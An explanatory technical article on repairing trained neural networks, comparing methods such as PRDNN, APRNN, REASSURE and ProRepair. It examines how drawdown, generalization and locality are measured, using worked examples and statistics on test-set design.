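# Drawdown, locality and generalization of repaired neural networks

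## What it means to repair a neural network, and what a repair can damage

Repairing a neural network means correcting a trained network that gives wrong outputs on some inputs. The person making the repair starts from known faults, such as misclassified photographs or situations in which an aircraft controller gives unsafe advice. They change the network's numerical settings, or attach something to it, until those faults are gone. Training a replacement from scratch can take days or weeks even for a modest image classifier, and it needs the original training data, which may be private, deleted or lost.

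Repair takes fewer resources, but in most networks every output depends on all the settings, so a change made for one input also affects the outputs for others. It may break some outputs that were correct, and it may fix unlisted faults of the same kind as the listed ones.

### Networks, weights and linear regions

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by *weights*, adds the results and a constant called a *bias*, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most important activation function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A classifier usually has one output per class and predicts the class with the highest output. Training sets the weights and biases by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce the error on example inputs.

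Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has one input *x*, three ReLU units and one output *y*:

h₁ = ReLU(−x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 2), h₃ = ReLU(0.5x)

y = 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ + h₃ − 0.5

For negative *x* only the first unit is on, and the output is −0.5x − 0.5. Between 0 and 2 only the third unit is on, and the output is 0.5x − 0.5. Above 2 the second and third units are both on, their slopes cancel, and the output stays at 0.5. An input's *activation pattern* is the list of units that are on for it, and the inputs that share a pattern form a *linear region*. This network has three linear regions, and its graph is a straight line on each. With more input variables the regions become polytopes (convex bodies with flat sides), and their number can grow exponentially with the size of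 the network.

A single weight in such a network can affect both the boundaries between regions and the slopes within them. If we double the weight from *x* into the second unit, that unit switches on at 1 instead of 2, which moves a boundary, and the slope beyond the boundary changes too. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) calls this *coupling*. Coupling makes repair hard to compute because changing a weight can change which formula gives the output at a fixed input.

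### Specifications and repairs

A repair needs a specification, which is a set of inputs together with the acceptable outputs for each. In a *point* specification, the set of inputs is finite. For each input *x*, the requirement on the repaired network N′ is usually a set of linear inequalities, A·N′(x) ≤ b. For example, "classify this image as a 7" can be written as nine linear inequalities, each requiring the output for 7 to be at least as large as one of the other nine outputs.

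A *region* specification imposes the same kind of requirement on every input in a polytope, which normally contains infinitely many. The polytope might be the line of images between a clear photograph and a foggy version of it, or all the positions an approaching aircraft could occupy within a certain range. A network can meet the requirement at every corner of the polytope and still violate it elsewhere. The small network above outputs 0 at x = −1 and x = 1 but −0.5 at x = 0, so a rule that the output must stay within 0.1 of zero holds at both ends and fails in the middle. Testing the corners is enough only when the polytope lies within a single linear region, where the graph has no bends.

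A *repair* is a network N′ that satisfies the specification when the original network N did not. Some methods keep the original architecture and change only the parameters, while others enlarge the network. A method performs *provable repair* if it guarantees that any network it returns satisfies the specification.

The small network also shows how damage arises. Tao and colleagues require its output to lie between −0.1 and 0.1 at x = −1.5 and at x = −0.5, where the original outputs are 0.25 and −0.25. Their method looks for the smallest change that achieves this. It moves the weight into the first unit from −1 to −0.4 and the final bias from −0.5 to −0.2, and the two outputs become 0.1 and −0.1. All inputs between these two points now satisfy the rule as well, because the output follows a straight line between them. But the final bias contributes to every output, so the output also rises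 by 0.3 for every positive *x*, even though the specification did not cover positive inputs. Whether that counts as harm depends on what the outputs are used for. In a classifier, a shift of this size might change no predictions or a great many.

### Four demands, and the word "drawdown"

Sotoudeh and Thakur set out four demands on a repair method, given a faulty network N and a set X of inputs it gets wrong:

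- **Efficacy:** the repaired network is correct on all of X.
- **Generalization:** it is also correct on inputs similar to those in X.
- **Locality:** it behaves as N did on inputs unlike those in X.
- **Efficiency:** the method finds the repair in reasonable time.

Efficacy has an exact meaning once the specification is fixed. Generalization and locality depend on which inputs count as "similar", which the specification does not define, so experimenters must define it through their choice of test inputs. Tao and colleagues illustrate the two properties with handwritten digits. If a network classifies a foggy 7 as a 5, then repairing that one image should also correct a foggy 9 that the network classifies as an 8, and it should not change how the network classifies a clear 2.

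Strict locality requires unchanged behavior, so it preserves mistakes as well as correct answers. Tao and colleagues instead require low *drawdown*, meaning that the repair should not break behavior that was already correct. This requirement is more lenient, and it is the one most experiments measure.

*Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) already used "drawdown" for the average change in a classifier's test error after a single edit, without crediting the word to anyone. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite the paper for its methods and its choice of test images but do not say that they took the word from it, so the word's origin remains uncertain. Other work on model editing has continued to use the term. For example, *Gradient Rewiring for Editable Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) reports "DrawDown" for networks that process graphs.

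The phenomenon was known before it was called drawdown. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe drawdown as a network forgetting what it had learned earlier, and they refer to research on *catastrophic forgetting*, the collapse of performance on old tasks when a network learns new ones. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kemker, McClure and colleagues, 2017) dates its recognition to 1989 and explains it as a conflict between plasticity and stability. Learning something new requires large weight changes, which disrupt what the weights encoded before. In one of the paper's experiments, a plain network learned five of the ten digits and then the other five one at a time. Its accuracy on the first five digits, averaged over the later stages, was 6% of that of a network trained on all the data at once.

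Repair differs from this setting in scale and purpose. It makes a few corrections to a network that should otherwise behave as before, and it involves no sequence of tasks, as Sinitsin and colleagues note. The same mechanism can still affect fine-tuning on a few faulty inputs.

### Why no single measure is enough

The simplest repair is a lookup table that returns a corrected answer for each listed input and otherwise leaves the network's output unchanged. Its efficacy is complete and its drawdown is zero, but its generalization is also zero, because any input that differs even slightly from a stored one goes to the unrepaired network. Sinitsin and colleagues mention such tables as a workaround already in use, but criticize them because an entry for one photograph doesn't correct the network's answer for the same object seen from another angle.

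Tao and colleagues built the table and compared it with their own method. On 100 foggy digits, it got every listed image right, as expected, with no drawdown and no generalization, and the repair took under a second. They also built a version for regions, which solves a small optimization problem to check whether an input lies inside one of the listed polytopes. This check slows down every run of the network.

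A method could therefore score perfectly on efficacy, drawdown and speed without correcting anything beyond its list. If drawdown is left out instead, a method could score perfectly while damaging the network's performance on other inputs. For example, if every image on the list is a foggy 8, a network that outputs "8" for every image has complete efficacy and the best possible generalization to other foggy eights, but it misclassifies about nine in ten ordinary digits. Low drawdown alone is even easier to achieve, since an unmodified network has none. The figures are informative only when read together for the same repaired network.

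### The families of repair method

*Layer-LP repair* finds new weights by solving a linear program, which means minimizing a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Standard software does this efficiently. Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, PRDNN, makes two copies of the network. One copy determines which units are on and the other computes the values, so a change to one layer of the second copy affects the output linearly. Tao and colleagues' tool, APRNN, keeps the original layout. It fixes in advance which units must be on for the relevant inputs, adds those conditions to the linear program, and can adjust more than one layer.

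*Patch repair* leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small network that outputs a correction. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) presents REASSURE, a tool that uses a linear program to find the smallest correction that works on the faulty linear region. A second component confines the correction to that region and a narrow border around it by outputting 1 inside the region and falling to 0 across the border. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also uses patch repair.

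*Minimal-modification repair* searches for the smallest change to a network's weights that removes the fault. It relies on a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network obeys a rule on every input in a given set. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the approach and changed only the output layer. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extended it to several layers. The search takes a lot of computation, and Fu and Li put the practical limit of such verification-based repair at a few hundred units.

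*Retraining* continues gradient descent with the corrected examples. One can rerun the original training with these examples added, or *fine-tune* the existing network on a smaller set collected after the faults were found. The outcome depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, so a run that fails with some settings may succeed with others. Fine-tuning can still meet a point specification exactly. Nawas, Tao and Thakur point out in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* that if a run stops only when the network gets every listed input right, any run that stops has met the specification. Fine-tuning gives no such guarantee for a region, because it can only sample points from it.

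ProRepair, a more recent method, does not fit neatly into any of these families. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a network into early layers, which extract features from the input, and later layers, which classify those features. The method first finds a small box of feature values for which the later layers are guaranteed to give the required output. It then uses gradient descent to adjust the early layers until the features of the input that caused the error fall inside the box.

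To enforce a rule over a region of inputs, the method uses gradient descent to repair the network on the input that appears to violate the rule most, then uses a verifier to check the whole region. If the verifier cannot confirm the rule, the method splits the region in two and tries again. Gradient descent alone doesn't guarantee that the rule holds, so the method returns a network only when the verifier has confirmed every piece.

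### Recurring test material

The same few datasets and networks appear throughout the repair literature. MNIST is a collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 10,000 images reserved for testing. MNIST-C contains the same test images with an artificial corruption, such as fog, applied. The pair is useful for studying repair because the errors on foggy digits have an obvious common cause, and researchers can check for harm by testing the repaired network on the uncorrupted originals. Before repair, the network that Sotoudeh and Thakur used classified 96.5% of uncorrupted digits correctly and about 20% of foggy ones.

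ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 validation images for measuring accuracy. ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions to those validation images at five levels of severity, so an experimenter can repair a network at one level and test it at the others. The Natural Adversarial Examples are 7,500 images that modern ImageNet networks commonly misclassify. One shows a fox squirrel that the image classifier SqueezeNet labels a sea lion with 99% confidence. These images share no visible feature that would explain the errors, and Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they could not build a meaningful generalization test from them, as did Tao and colleagues.

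ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its networks takes five numbers that describe the aircraft and an intruder, and selects one of five advisories, such as "clear of conflict". The network that appears most often, N₂,₉, has seven layers and 13,350 parameters, and violates at least one of the safety properties that researchers have written for the system.

HCAS is a simplified version of ACAS Xu that has three inputs and even smaller networks. The one that Fu and Li repaired has about 3,000 parameters. They chose HCAS because PRDNN's technique for listing linear regions does not work beyond two dimensions, so they could not use ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, for the comparison they wanted. One of their rules for HCAS is that the network must advise "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Such a rule determines the correct output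 for every input in a region, so nobody has to label examples, and a verifier can check the repaired network against the rule.

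## How damage and generalization are measured

Most evaluations of a repair compare accuracies, where accuracy is the share of a set of inputs that a network gets right. The experimenter runs the original network N and the repaired network N′ on two test sets. The *drawdown set* holds inputs unlike those in the *repair set* (the inputs that the repair had to fix). The *generalization set* holds inputs that resemble the repair set but do not belong to it. Tao and colleagues define the two measures as differences:

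drawdown = acc(N, S) − acc(N′, S), where S is the drawdown set

generalization = acc(N′, S) − acc(N, S), where S is the generalization set

Sotoudeh and Thakur use the same formulas. The results are in percentage points, although both papers print them with a percent sign. Drawdown can be negative. One of Tao and colleagues' repairs has a drawdown of −0.07, so the repaired network classified seven more of the 10,000 clean test digits correctly than the original did.

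Both numbers depend on what counts as correct. For ImageNet, Tao and colleagues report top-1 accuracy, where the highest-scoring class must be the right one, and top-5 accuracy, where the right class only has to be among the five highest. One of their repairs has a drawdown of 1.33 points in top-1 accuracy and 0.66 points in top-5 accuracy.

Generalization also depends on the starting point, because a network that already gets 94% of a set right can gain at most six points. Ma and colleagues use "generalization" for the repaired network's accuracy, not for the gain, but they list the original accuracies in the same table, so readers can calculate the gain. In their tests on foggy digits, the original network scored 23.20%. ProRepair raised this to 81.93%, a gain of 58.7 points, and REASSURE left it unchanged. PRDNN scored higher, 93.49%, on digits with a dotted line drawn across them, but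 the original network had scored 94.21% on those digits, so the repair made it slightly worse.

### Broken inputs behind a net figure

Suppose a network classifies 9,650 of 10,000 test images correctly before a repair and 9,410 afterwards. The drawdown is 2.4 points, but many different repairs produce that number. If *broken* is the number of images that went from right to wrong, *fixed* is the number that went from wrong to right, and n is the size of the set, then

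drawdown = (broken − fixed) / n

The original network got 350 images wrong, so the repair could have fixed between 0 and 350 of them and broken between 240 and 590 others.

| | Nothing fixed | Most errors fixed | All errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken images | 240 | 540 | 590 |
| Fixed images | 0 | 300 | 350 |
| Correct after repair | 9,410 | 9,410 | 9,410 |
| Drawdown | 2.4 points | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
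| Broken, as a share of all images | 2.4% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Broken, as a share of images correct before | 2.5% | 5.6% | 6.1% |

In research on software updates, *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls a broken input a *negative flip* and defines the negative flip rate as broken / n. The researchers trained the same architecture twice on ImageNet. The two networks had almost identical error rates, 30.24% and 30.29%, but on 6.44% of all validation images, the first was right and the second was wrong. Of the 50,000 images, about 3,220 were broken and about 3,195 fixed, for a drawdown of 0.05 points.

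That experiment involved no repair, so it gives a baseline for retraining from scratch. Someone who adds a few corrected examples to the training data and retrains from scratch could expect the new random start alone to break thousands of images, with a drawdown close to zero. Yan and colleagues also tried adding a training term that pulls the new network's outputs towards the old one's, most strongly on images that the old network got right. The flip rate fell to 2.35% while the error rate stayed at about 30.5%.

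Flip rates from different papers may have different denominators. *RepTran* (2026), which repairs transformer models, divides by the inputs that were correct before:

break rate = broken / correct before

It pairs this with a *repair rate*, the share of the targeted kind of misclassification in the test set that the repair corrects. The two rates keep damage and improvement apart, so one cannot cancel the other. Yan and colleagues also give a relative rate, for comparing datasets of different difficulty:

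relative negative flip rate = negative flip rate / (old accuracy × new error rate)

The denominator is the flip rate expected if the two networks' errors were independent. For the two ImageNet networks above, the relative rate is 30.5%, so flips were about a third as common as they would be with independent errors.

A simpler solution is to include in the drawdown set only inputs that the original network handled correctly, so that the repair has nothing to fix there. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) do this with test images in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, which repairs classifiers by finding harmful training examples and removing their influence. Accuracy on their set starts at 100%, so any drop is the share of images that the repair broke. Sotoudeh and Thakur's drawdown set for the aircraft network also contains only points that the network handled correctly.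 Their drawdown sets of ordinary images include some that the network misclassified, so the number of broken images there remains unknown.

The generalization figure is also a net figure. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiment on digits, the original network classified 1,950 of 10,000 foggy test digits correctly, and one repair raised this to 6,550. The gain of 46 points could mean that the repair fixed 4,600 digits and broke none, or that it fixed 6,550 and broke all 1,950. The second possibility is very unlikely, but it is plausible that the repair broke some of the foggy digits it was supposed to help with, and the published figure doesn't show whether it did.

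Broken inputs have a cost even when accuracy rises. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NeuRecover*, point out that in safety work engineers have to examine failed cases and explain them, and each new failure means doing some of this again. They call broken inputs *regressions* and built a repair tool to limit them. Its predecessor, Arachne, searches for new values for a few weights and scores each candidate as follows:

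fitness = (patched + 1) / (loss on failing inputs + 1) + (intact + 1) / (loss on correct inputs + 1)

Here *patched* counts the failing inputs that the candidate corrects, and *intact* counts how many inputs in a random sample of previously correct ones are still correct. "Loss" is the training error measure. The search therefore counts broken inputs directly, but it adds the two terms, so enough fixes can outweigh a broken input. Tokui and colleagues also consider it a weakness that Arachne chooses which weights to change using only misclassified inputs. NeuRecover also uses inputs that the network learned to classify correctly during training, and avoids changing the weights that matter to them.

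Such a search can only count inputs it has. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes suppressing regressions on unknown data as "inherently difficult". When the search was required to cause no regressions on either training or test data, it repaired one input or none. Zero regressions on data that guided the repair is a weaker result than zero on fresh data, so a paper should state which kind of data it used for the count.

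An update can also make a model easier to fool on an input without changing the input's predicted class. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) therefore also counts "robustness negative flips", where the old model withstood small adversarial changes to an input and the new one does not. Drawdown does not capture these flips, because the new model still classifies the unaltered input correctly.

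### Changes in the outputs themselves

Fu and Li measure how far the outputs move, whether or not the predicted class changes. Their *norm difference* is an average over a set S:

norm difference = average over x in S of ‖N′(x) − N(x)‖

The bars stand for the size of the change, either the largest change in any one output (the L∞ norm) or the Euclidean length (L2). Fu and Li compute this size on ordinary data, calling the result ND, and on random points in or near the repaired areas, calling it NDP. They give its maximum as 1 for L∞ and √2 for L2, as it would be if the outputs were probabilities.

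Norm difference (ND) is closer than accuracy to measuring strict locality, but it is unsigned, so correcting an unlisted error and breaking a correct answer both increase it. Because it is an average, it also cannot distinguish a tiny shift on every input from a large shift on a few. An ND of 0.001 could mean that every output moved by 0.001, or that the output moved by the maximum on one input in a thousand.

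The size of the ND is also a poor guide to how many predictions changed. When PRDNN repairs ten digits on MNIST, the ND is 0.0141 and accuracy falls by 0.2 points. When it repairs 87 regions on HCAS, the simplified collision-avoidance network, the ND is only 0.0014, but accuracy falls by 12.3 points. If a network's highest scores are close together, a very small shift is enough to change the advice. ND values are therefore useful for comparing repairs of the same network but misleading for comparing repairs of different networks.

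The value near the repaired inputs is harder to interpret. A repair has to change the outputs there, and a network that was confidently wrong needs a large change. Some of the change may also be useful generalization. Fu and Li introduce this measure, NDP, as their measure of locality, but when they discuss the HCAS results they use ND for locality and NDP for minimality. The later usage makes more sense, since locality concerns changes away from the repair.

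### Checks against rules

Where a written rule applies, an experimenter can count violations of it. Fu and Li's *negative side effect* counts whole linear regions:

negative side effect = correct regions made incorrect / correct regions checked

Both counts leave out the repaired area. In the HCAS experiment, Fu and Li repaired the network to obey a rule about intruders approaching from the left, then checked the mirror-image rule about intruders from the right. The original network obeyed this second rule in 79 regions. A region becomes incorrect if the rule fails anywhere inside it, so the check covers infinitely many inputs, unlike a test set.

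With only 79 regions, though, each one accounts for about 1.3 percentage points, so the 4% and 8% that Fu and Li report for some PRDNN repairs correspond to about three and six regions. A region that aircraft pass through constantly counts the same as one they never enter. The largest gap is that the measure covers only the area where the mirror-image rule applies. After PRDNN repaired all 87 faulty regions, the negative side effect was 0%, but damage outside the 79 regions had lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 85.6%. This accuracy was measured on the training data because there was no separate test data.

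For ACAS Xu, Tao and colleagues count points instead. They combine the five safety properties that apply to the network N₂,₉ into one rule φ and define:

property drawdown = share of points obeying φ before the repair that violate it afterwards

property generalization = share of points violating φ before the repair that obey it afterwards

The points in the generalization set lie outside the repaired polytopes. The drawdown set contains only points the network got right before repair, and the generalization set only points it got wrong, so neither measure is a net of gains and losses.

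These measures are weak because a rule usually permits more than one answer. One of the five properties, φ₈, allows either of two advisories, so a repair could switch the network from one to the other at every point without adding to property drawdown. Where no rule applies, a repair could also change good advice into bad without affecting the score. Sotoudeh and Thakur use a stricter requirement in their own repair of φ₈. At each point where they impose the rule, they require whichever of the two permitted advisories the original network scored higher.

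### How experimenters choose the test sets

A generalization score depends heavily on how similar the held-out inputs are to the repaired ones, and this similarity varies a good deal between papers. In their ImageNet experiment, Tao and colleagues repaired a network on 50 photographs with fog of severity 3, then tested it on the same 50 photographs with fog of severity 1, 2, 4 and 5. A good score on this test shows that the repair still works when the amount of fog changes, but not that it works on foggy photographs of anything else. For digits they used a harder test, repairing the network on 100 foggy images and testing it on 9,000 others.

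One of their experiments includes both kinds of generalization set. They repaired five foggy eights, each over a range of rotations spanned by seven angles from −30° to 30°. One set consists of other foggy eights at those seven angles, and the other consists of the same five eights at every whole degree in the range. The gains were 61.0 and 63.5 points, so the repair carried over to new images almost as well as to new angles. But the whole-degree steps include the seven repaired angles, and unless the experimenters removed those images, part of the second gain comes from images the repair was guaranteed to fix. Both sets also contain only eights, so a repair that made the network more likely to answer "8" would do well on either, and the harm would show only on the drawdown set, which has all ten digits.

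The Natural Adversarial Examples lack a shared cause of error, so repairs of them have no generalization score, which is different from a score of zero. Tanno and colleagues' procedure suggests a way to measure generalization here. They divide the known failures at random, use one part to guide the repair and test on the other, so nobody has to judge which inputs are similar. Splitting these photographs the same way would show whether correcting some of them helps with the others, even if the reason is unknown.

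A drawdown set that includes the repaired inputs can make damage look smaller. Fu and Li repair misclassified images from the MNIST test set, then measure accuracy on the whole test set, including the repaired images. With 100 images repaired, REASSURE's accuracy rises from 98.0% to 99.0%, which is exactly the gain that correcting 100 of 10,000 images would produce. PRDNN's accuracy falls from 98.0% to 96.1%, a loss of 1.9 points. On the 9,900 images that were not repaired, its number of correct answers falls from 9,800 to 9,510, a loss of 2.9 points.

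The overlap in Sotoudeh and Thakur's digit experiment is less obvious. They define the drawdown set as inputs unlike the repair set, and use clean digits. But each item in the repair set is a line of images running from a clean digit to its foggy version, and the repaired network must classify every image on the line correctly, including the clean digit. This is a sensible repair specification, but it makes low drawdown on clean digits easier to achieve than when the repair set contains only foggy images, as in Tao and colleagues' test on 100 digits.

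In their ImageNet experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired each of ten layers separately and reported the layer with the lowest drawdown. They chose that layer using the same images that supply the published figure, which therefore tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of ten noisy measurements. Ordinary fine-tuning changed all layers at once, so it involved no choice of layer, although they did tune its settings by hand. Choosing the layer on a separate set of images would have removed the bias.

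### What a sample can support

The ImageNet drawdown set in that experiment has about 500 images, so each image is worth 0.2 points. The lowest PRDNN drawdown, 1.1 points, is a net loss of five or six images. Whether a figure like this is distinguishable from zero depends on the number of broken and fixed images behind it. For a random sample, the standard error of drawdown is

√(broken + fixed − (broken − fixed)² / n) / n

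and a 95% margin is about twice that. If the 1.1 points consist entirely of broken images, the margin is about 0.9 points, and any fixed images make it wider. In the earlier example with 10,000 images, the margin on the 2.4-point drawdown is 0.3 points if nothing was fixed and nearly 0.6 if 300 images were. A paper that publishes only the two accuracies does not give readers enough information to calculate it.

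A repair may have broken some inputs even if the test finds none. Sotoudeh and Thakur's repaired aircraft network handled all 5,466 points in the drawdown set correctly. If the repair broke a share p of all inputs and the points are independent, the chance of finding no broken ones is (1 − p)^5466. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.055%, so the test supports only the claim that the repair probably broke fewer than one in 1,800 inputs.

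However, the points were probably not independent. Sotoudeh and Thakur took the generalization points from 12 randomly chosen two-dimensional slices of the input space, and they say they sampled the drawdown points similarly. Points on the same slice may well break together. In the extreme case, where each slice is either entirely intact or entirely broken, 5,466 points from 12 slices amount to 12 trials, and the 95% limit on broken slices is 22%. The correct limit is presumably between this and the limit for independent points, but the published information is not enough to determine where.

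Samples can be much larger when a rule or a reference program supplies the right answers. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), in which a language model repairs small decision networks by editing their weights, searched about 20 million further requests per repair for broken decisions. One repair wrongly escalated 38 requests per million. A random test of 5,466 requests would have missed that fault about four times in five.

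Tao and colleagues' drawdown set for ACAS Xu is larger still, at 283,772,487 points. At that size, random error hardly matters, and it is more important that the points resemble the situations aircraft meet. The percentages also become misleading, since APRNN's property drawdown of 0.60% on this set amounts to about 1.7 million points where the network satisfied the rules before repair and no longer does.

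### Bounding the change over a whole region

Testing a sample of inputs cannot rule out that a repair damaged the network's behavior in a small area between the tested points. *Differential verification* addresses this by calculating a limit on how much two networks' outputs can differ anywhere in a region.

Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting gives very loose bounds on how much a repair changes the output. In the three-unit network introduced earlier, the repair changed the weight into the first unit from −1 to −0.4 and the final bias from −0.5 to −0.2. For *x* between 0 and 4, the first unit is off and the other two each lie between 0 and 2. Treating the units as independent, we get an output between −1.5 and 1.5 for the original network and between −1.2 and 1.8 for the repaired one. Subtracting these ranges shows only that the repair lowered the output by at most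 2.7 or raised it by at most 3.3.

Differential verification instead runs the two networks side by side and tracks the difference at every unit. Suppose a layer has weights W and biases b before the repair, W′ and b′ after it, and receives inputs h and h′. The difference between its two weighted sums is

W′(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)h + (b′ − b)

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the others come from changes to this layer. A ReLU cannot enlarge a difference. If the sums differ by an amount between l and u, the outputs differ by an amount between min(l, 0) and max(u, 0). Repeating these two steps layer by layer gives a range for the final difference.

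In the example, none of the three units changes for *x* between 0 and 4, so the method finds that the output rises by exactly the 0.3 added to the final bias. For *x* between −2 and 0, the first unit's sum changes by 0.6*x*, which lies between −1.2 and 0. The final layer halves this change and adds 0.3, so the output changes by at most 0.3 in either direction.

For a classifier, such a bound can prove that no prediction in a region has changed. This holds if no output moves by more than δ within the region and the original network's top class leads every other class by more than 2δ throughout it. If the lead is smaller, the result is inconclusive, because a shift of δ might still leave the prediction unchanged. The ranges also widen as regions grow and networks get deeper. Someone also has to specify the region, which is straightforward for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but much harder for "all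 clean photographs", which do not fill any simple shape.

The evaluations of PRDNN, REASSURE and APRNN do not use differential verification. ProRepair includes a verifier, but it checks the repaired network against a rule, and none of ProRepair's three published measures bounds how much the repaired network differs from the original.

Some of these tools could compute such a bound with little extra work. PRDNN leaves the boundaries between linear regions where they were, so the difference between the original and repaired networks is affine within each region, and its largest value occurs at a corner. PRDNN already lists these corners for the lines and planes it repairs, and it could also list them for lines and planes it was not asked to change. The bound is even simpler to compute for REASSURE, because the difference between the two networks is the output of the added patch.

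## What has been proved about inputs a repair should not touch

Test sets reveal damage only after a repair, but some repair methods come with theorems that limit the change in advance. PRDNN and the minimal-modification methods guarantee the smallest possible change to the network's weights. REASSURE guarantees that the outputs change only in one part of the input space. REASSURE's guarantee is much stronger, because a small change to the weights can still change the outputs a lot for inputs outside the repair specification.

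### How PRDNN makes the outputs linear in the weights

The two copies of the network in Sotoudeh and Thakur's PRDNN start with the same weights. The *activation copy* determines which ReLU units are on, and the *value copy* computes the output. If a unit is on in the activation copy, the value copy passes on its own sum for that unit, even if the sum is negative. Otherwise, it passes on zero. As long as both copies have the same weights, the output is exactly the original network's. The repair then changes only one layer of the value copy.

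For a fixed input, the new weights cannot switch any unit on or off. The layers before the repaired one deliver constants to it, and the layers after it only multiply by constants and add. The output is therefore linear in the weight changes Δ:

N′(x) = N(x) + J(x)Δ

J(x), the *Jacobian*, lists how far the output moves per unit change in each weight. In an ordinary network this formula is only an approximation for small changes, but here it is exact for changes of any size. The formula would fail if the repair changed two layers at once, because the unknown weights of one layer would multiply those of the other. It still holds for curved activation functions such as tanh, because the value copy uses the tangent to the curve at the activation copy's sum.

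With this formula, each requirement A·N′(x) ≤ b becomes a set of linear inequalities in Δ. A linear program can then minimize the size of Δ, measured as the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ₁ norm) or the largest single change (the ℓ∞ norm). Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the program either returns the smallest repair to the chosen layer of the value copy or shows that none exists. The method runs in polynomial time, whereas repairing even one layer of an ordinary network is NP-hard. The minimum applies only to the chosen layer and norm, so a smaller change may exist in another layer.

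### The smallest repair of a one-input network

Sotoudeh and Thakur demonstrate the method on a network with one input and three ReLU units. One unit is on only for negative inputs. For *x* between 0 and 2, the other two determine the output:

h₂ = ReLU(x), h₃ = ReLU(x − 1), y = −h₂ + h₃

The output falls from 0 to −1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at −1. The specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, where it is −0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5, where it is −1. Let Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights into h₂ and h₃, and Δ₄ the change to the bias of h₃. Then

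N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

The requirement at 0.5 means Δ₂ must be at least 0.6. Setting Δ₂ to 0.6 lowers the output at 1.5 by 0.9, but that output needs to rise, so Δ₃ and Δ₄ together have to raise it by 1.7. A unit of Δ₃ raises it by 1.5 and a unit of Δ₄ by only 1, so the smallest ℓ₁ repair uses Δ₃ alone, at about 1.13.

The repaired output is −1.6x below x = 1 and 0.533x − 1 above it. It has moved by 0.3 at x = 0.5 and by 0.8 at x = 1.5, as the specification required. The largest change in the whole range is at x = 2, which the specification does not cover. The output there has moved by about 1.07, from −1 to 0.07.

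Other repairs of the same layer meet the same specification:

| | Smallest ℓ₁ change | Smallest ℓ∞ change | Larger ℓ₁ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ₂, Δ₃, Δ₄ | 0.6, 1.13, 0 | 0.6, 0.68, 0.68 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Sum of weight changes | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| Largest weight change | 1.13 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Output at x = 2 (originally −1) | 0.07 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| Largest output change between 0 and 2 | 1.07 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

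The repair in the last column changes the outputs least, although it is not minimal in either norm. No repair could change them less by that measure, because the specification requires a change of 0.8 at x = 1.5.

Minimizing the ℓ∞ norm can also alter the output for every negative input. The weight into the first unit, which handles negative inputs, does not appear in either equation. Minimizing the ℓ₁ norm leaves this weight unchanged because any change would add to the sum. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the program can change it by up to 0.68 without increasing the norm.

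The example also shows that separating the two copies can make the output jump. In an ordinary ReLU network, a unit's sum is zero when it switches on, so the output is continuous. After the repair, the activation copy still switches h₃ on at x = 1, but the sum in the value copy is already 1.13 there. The output therefore jumps from −1.6 to −0.47, and nearly identical inputs on either side get very different outputs.

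### Why a small weight change does not limit the change in outputs

The change at any input is J(x)Δ, but the linear program includes J(x) only for the listed inputs. In the example, the output is more sensitive to the weights at x = 2, which is not listed, than at either listed input. Beyond 2 the change keeps growing by 0.533 for each unit of *x*, so at x = 10 it would be 5.3.

If the inputs lie within known limits, the largest entry of J(x) times the ℓ₁ norm of Δ bounds the change. At x = 2 this bound is about 3.5, more than three times the actual change. In a deep network, the entries of J(x) also depend on all the later layers, so the same Δ can have a negligible effect in one network and a very large one in another.

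The size of a weight change also depends on how the network represents its function. If we multiply the weight and bias of h₃ by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten, every output stays the same. The smallest ℓ₁ repair still produces exactly the same repaired outputs, but its size rises from 1.73 to about 11.9. The size of a weight change therefore can't be used to compare damage between networks, and it is an unreliable measure of damage even within one network.

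### Minimal modification of the original network

Goldberger and colleagues define the smallest change as the one that minimizes a norm of the differences between all corresponding weights in the original and repaired networks. They do this without making a second copy of the network.

Their search also changes one layer at a time. For a fixed input, the values entering that layer are constants, so the researchers build a new network whose inputs are the weight changes and whose outputs are those of the modified network. A verifier then checks whether any changes within a limit δ correct the fault, and a binary search on δ finds the smallest limit that works, up to a small tolerance. With several faulty inputs, they need a copy of the new network for each, which makes verification much harder. If the repair changes only the output layer and uses the ℓ∞ norm, a linear program is enough.

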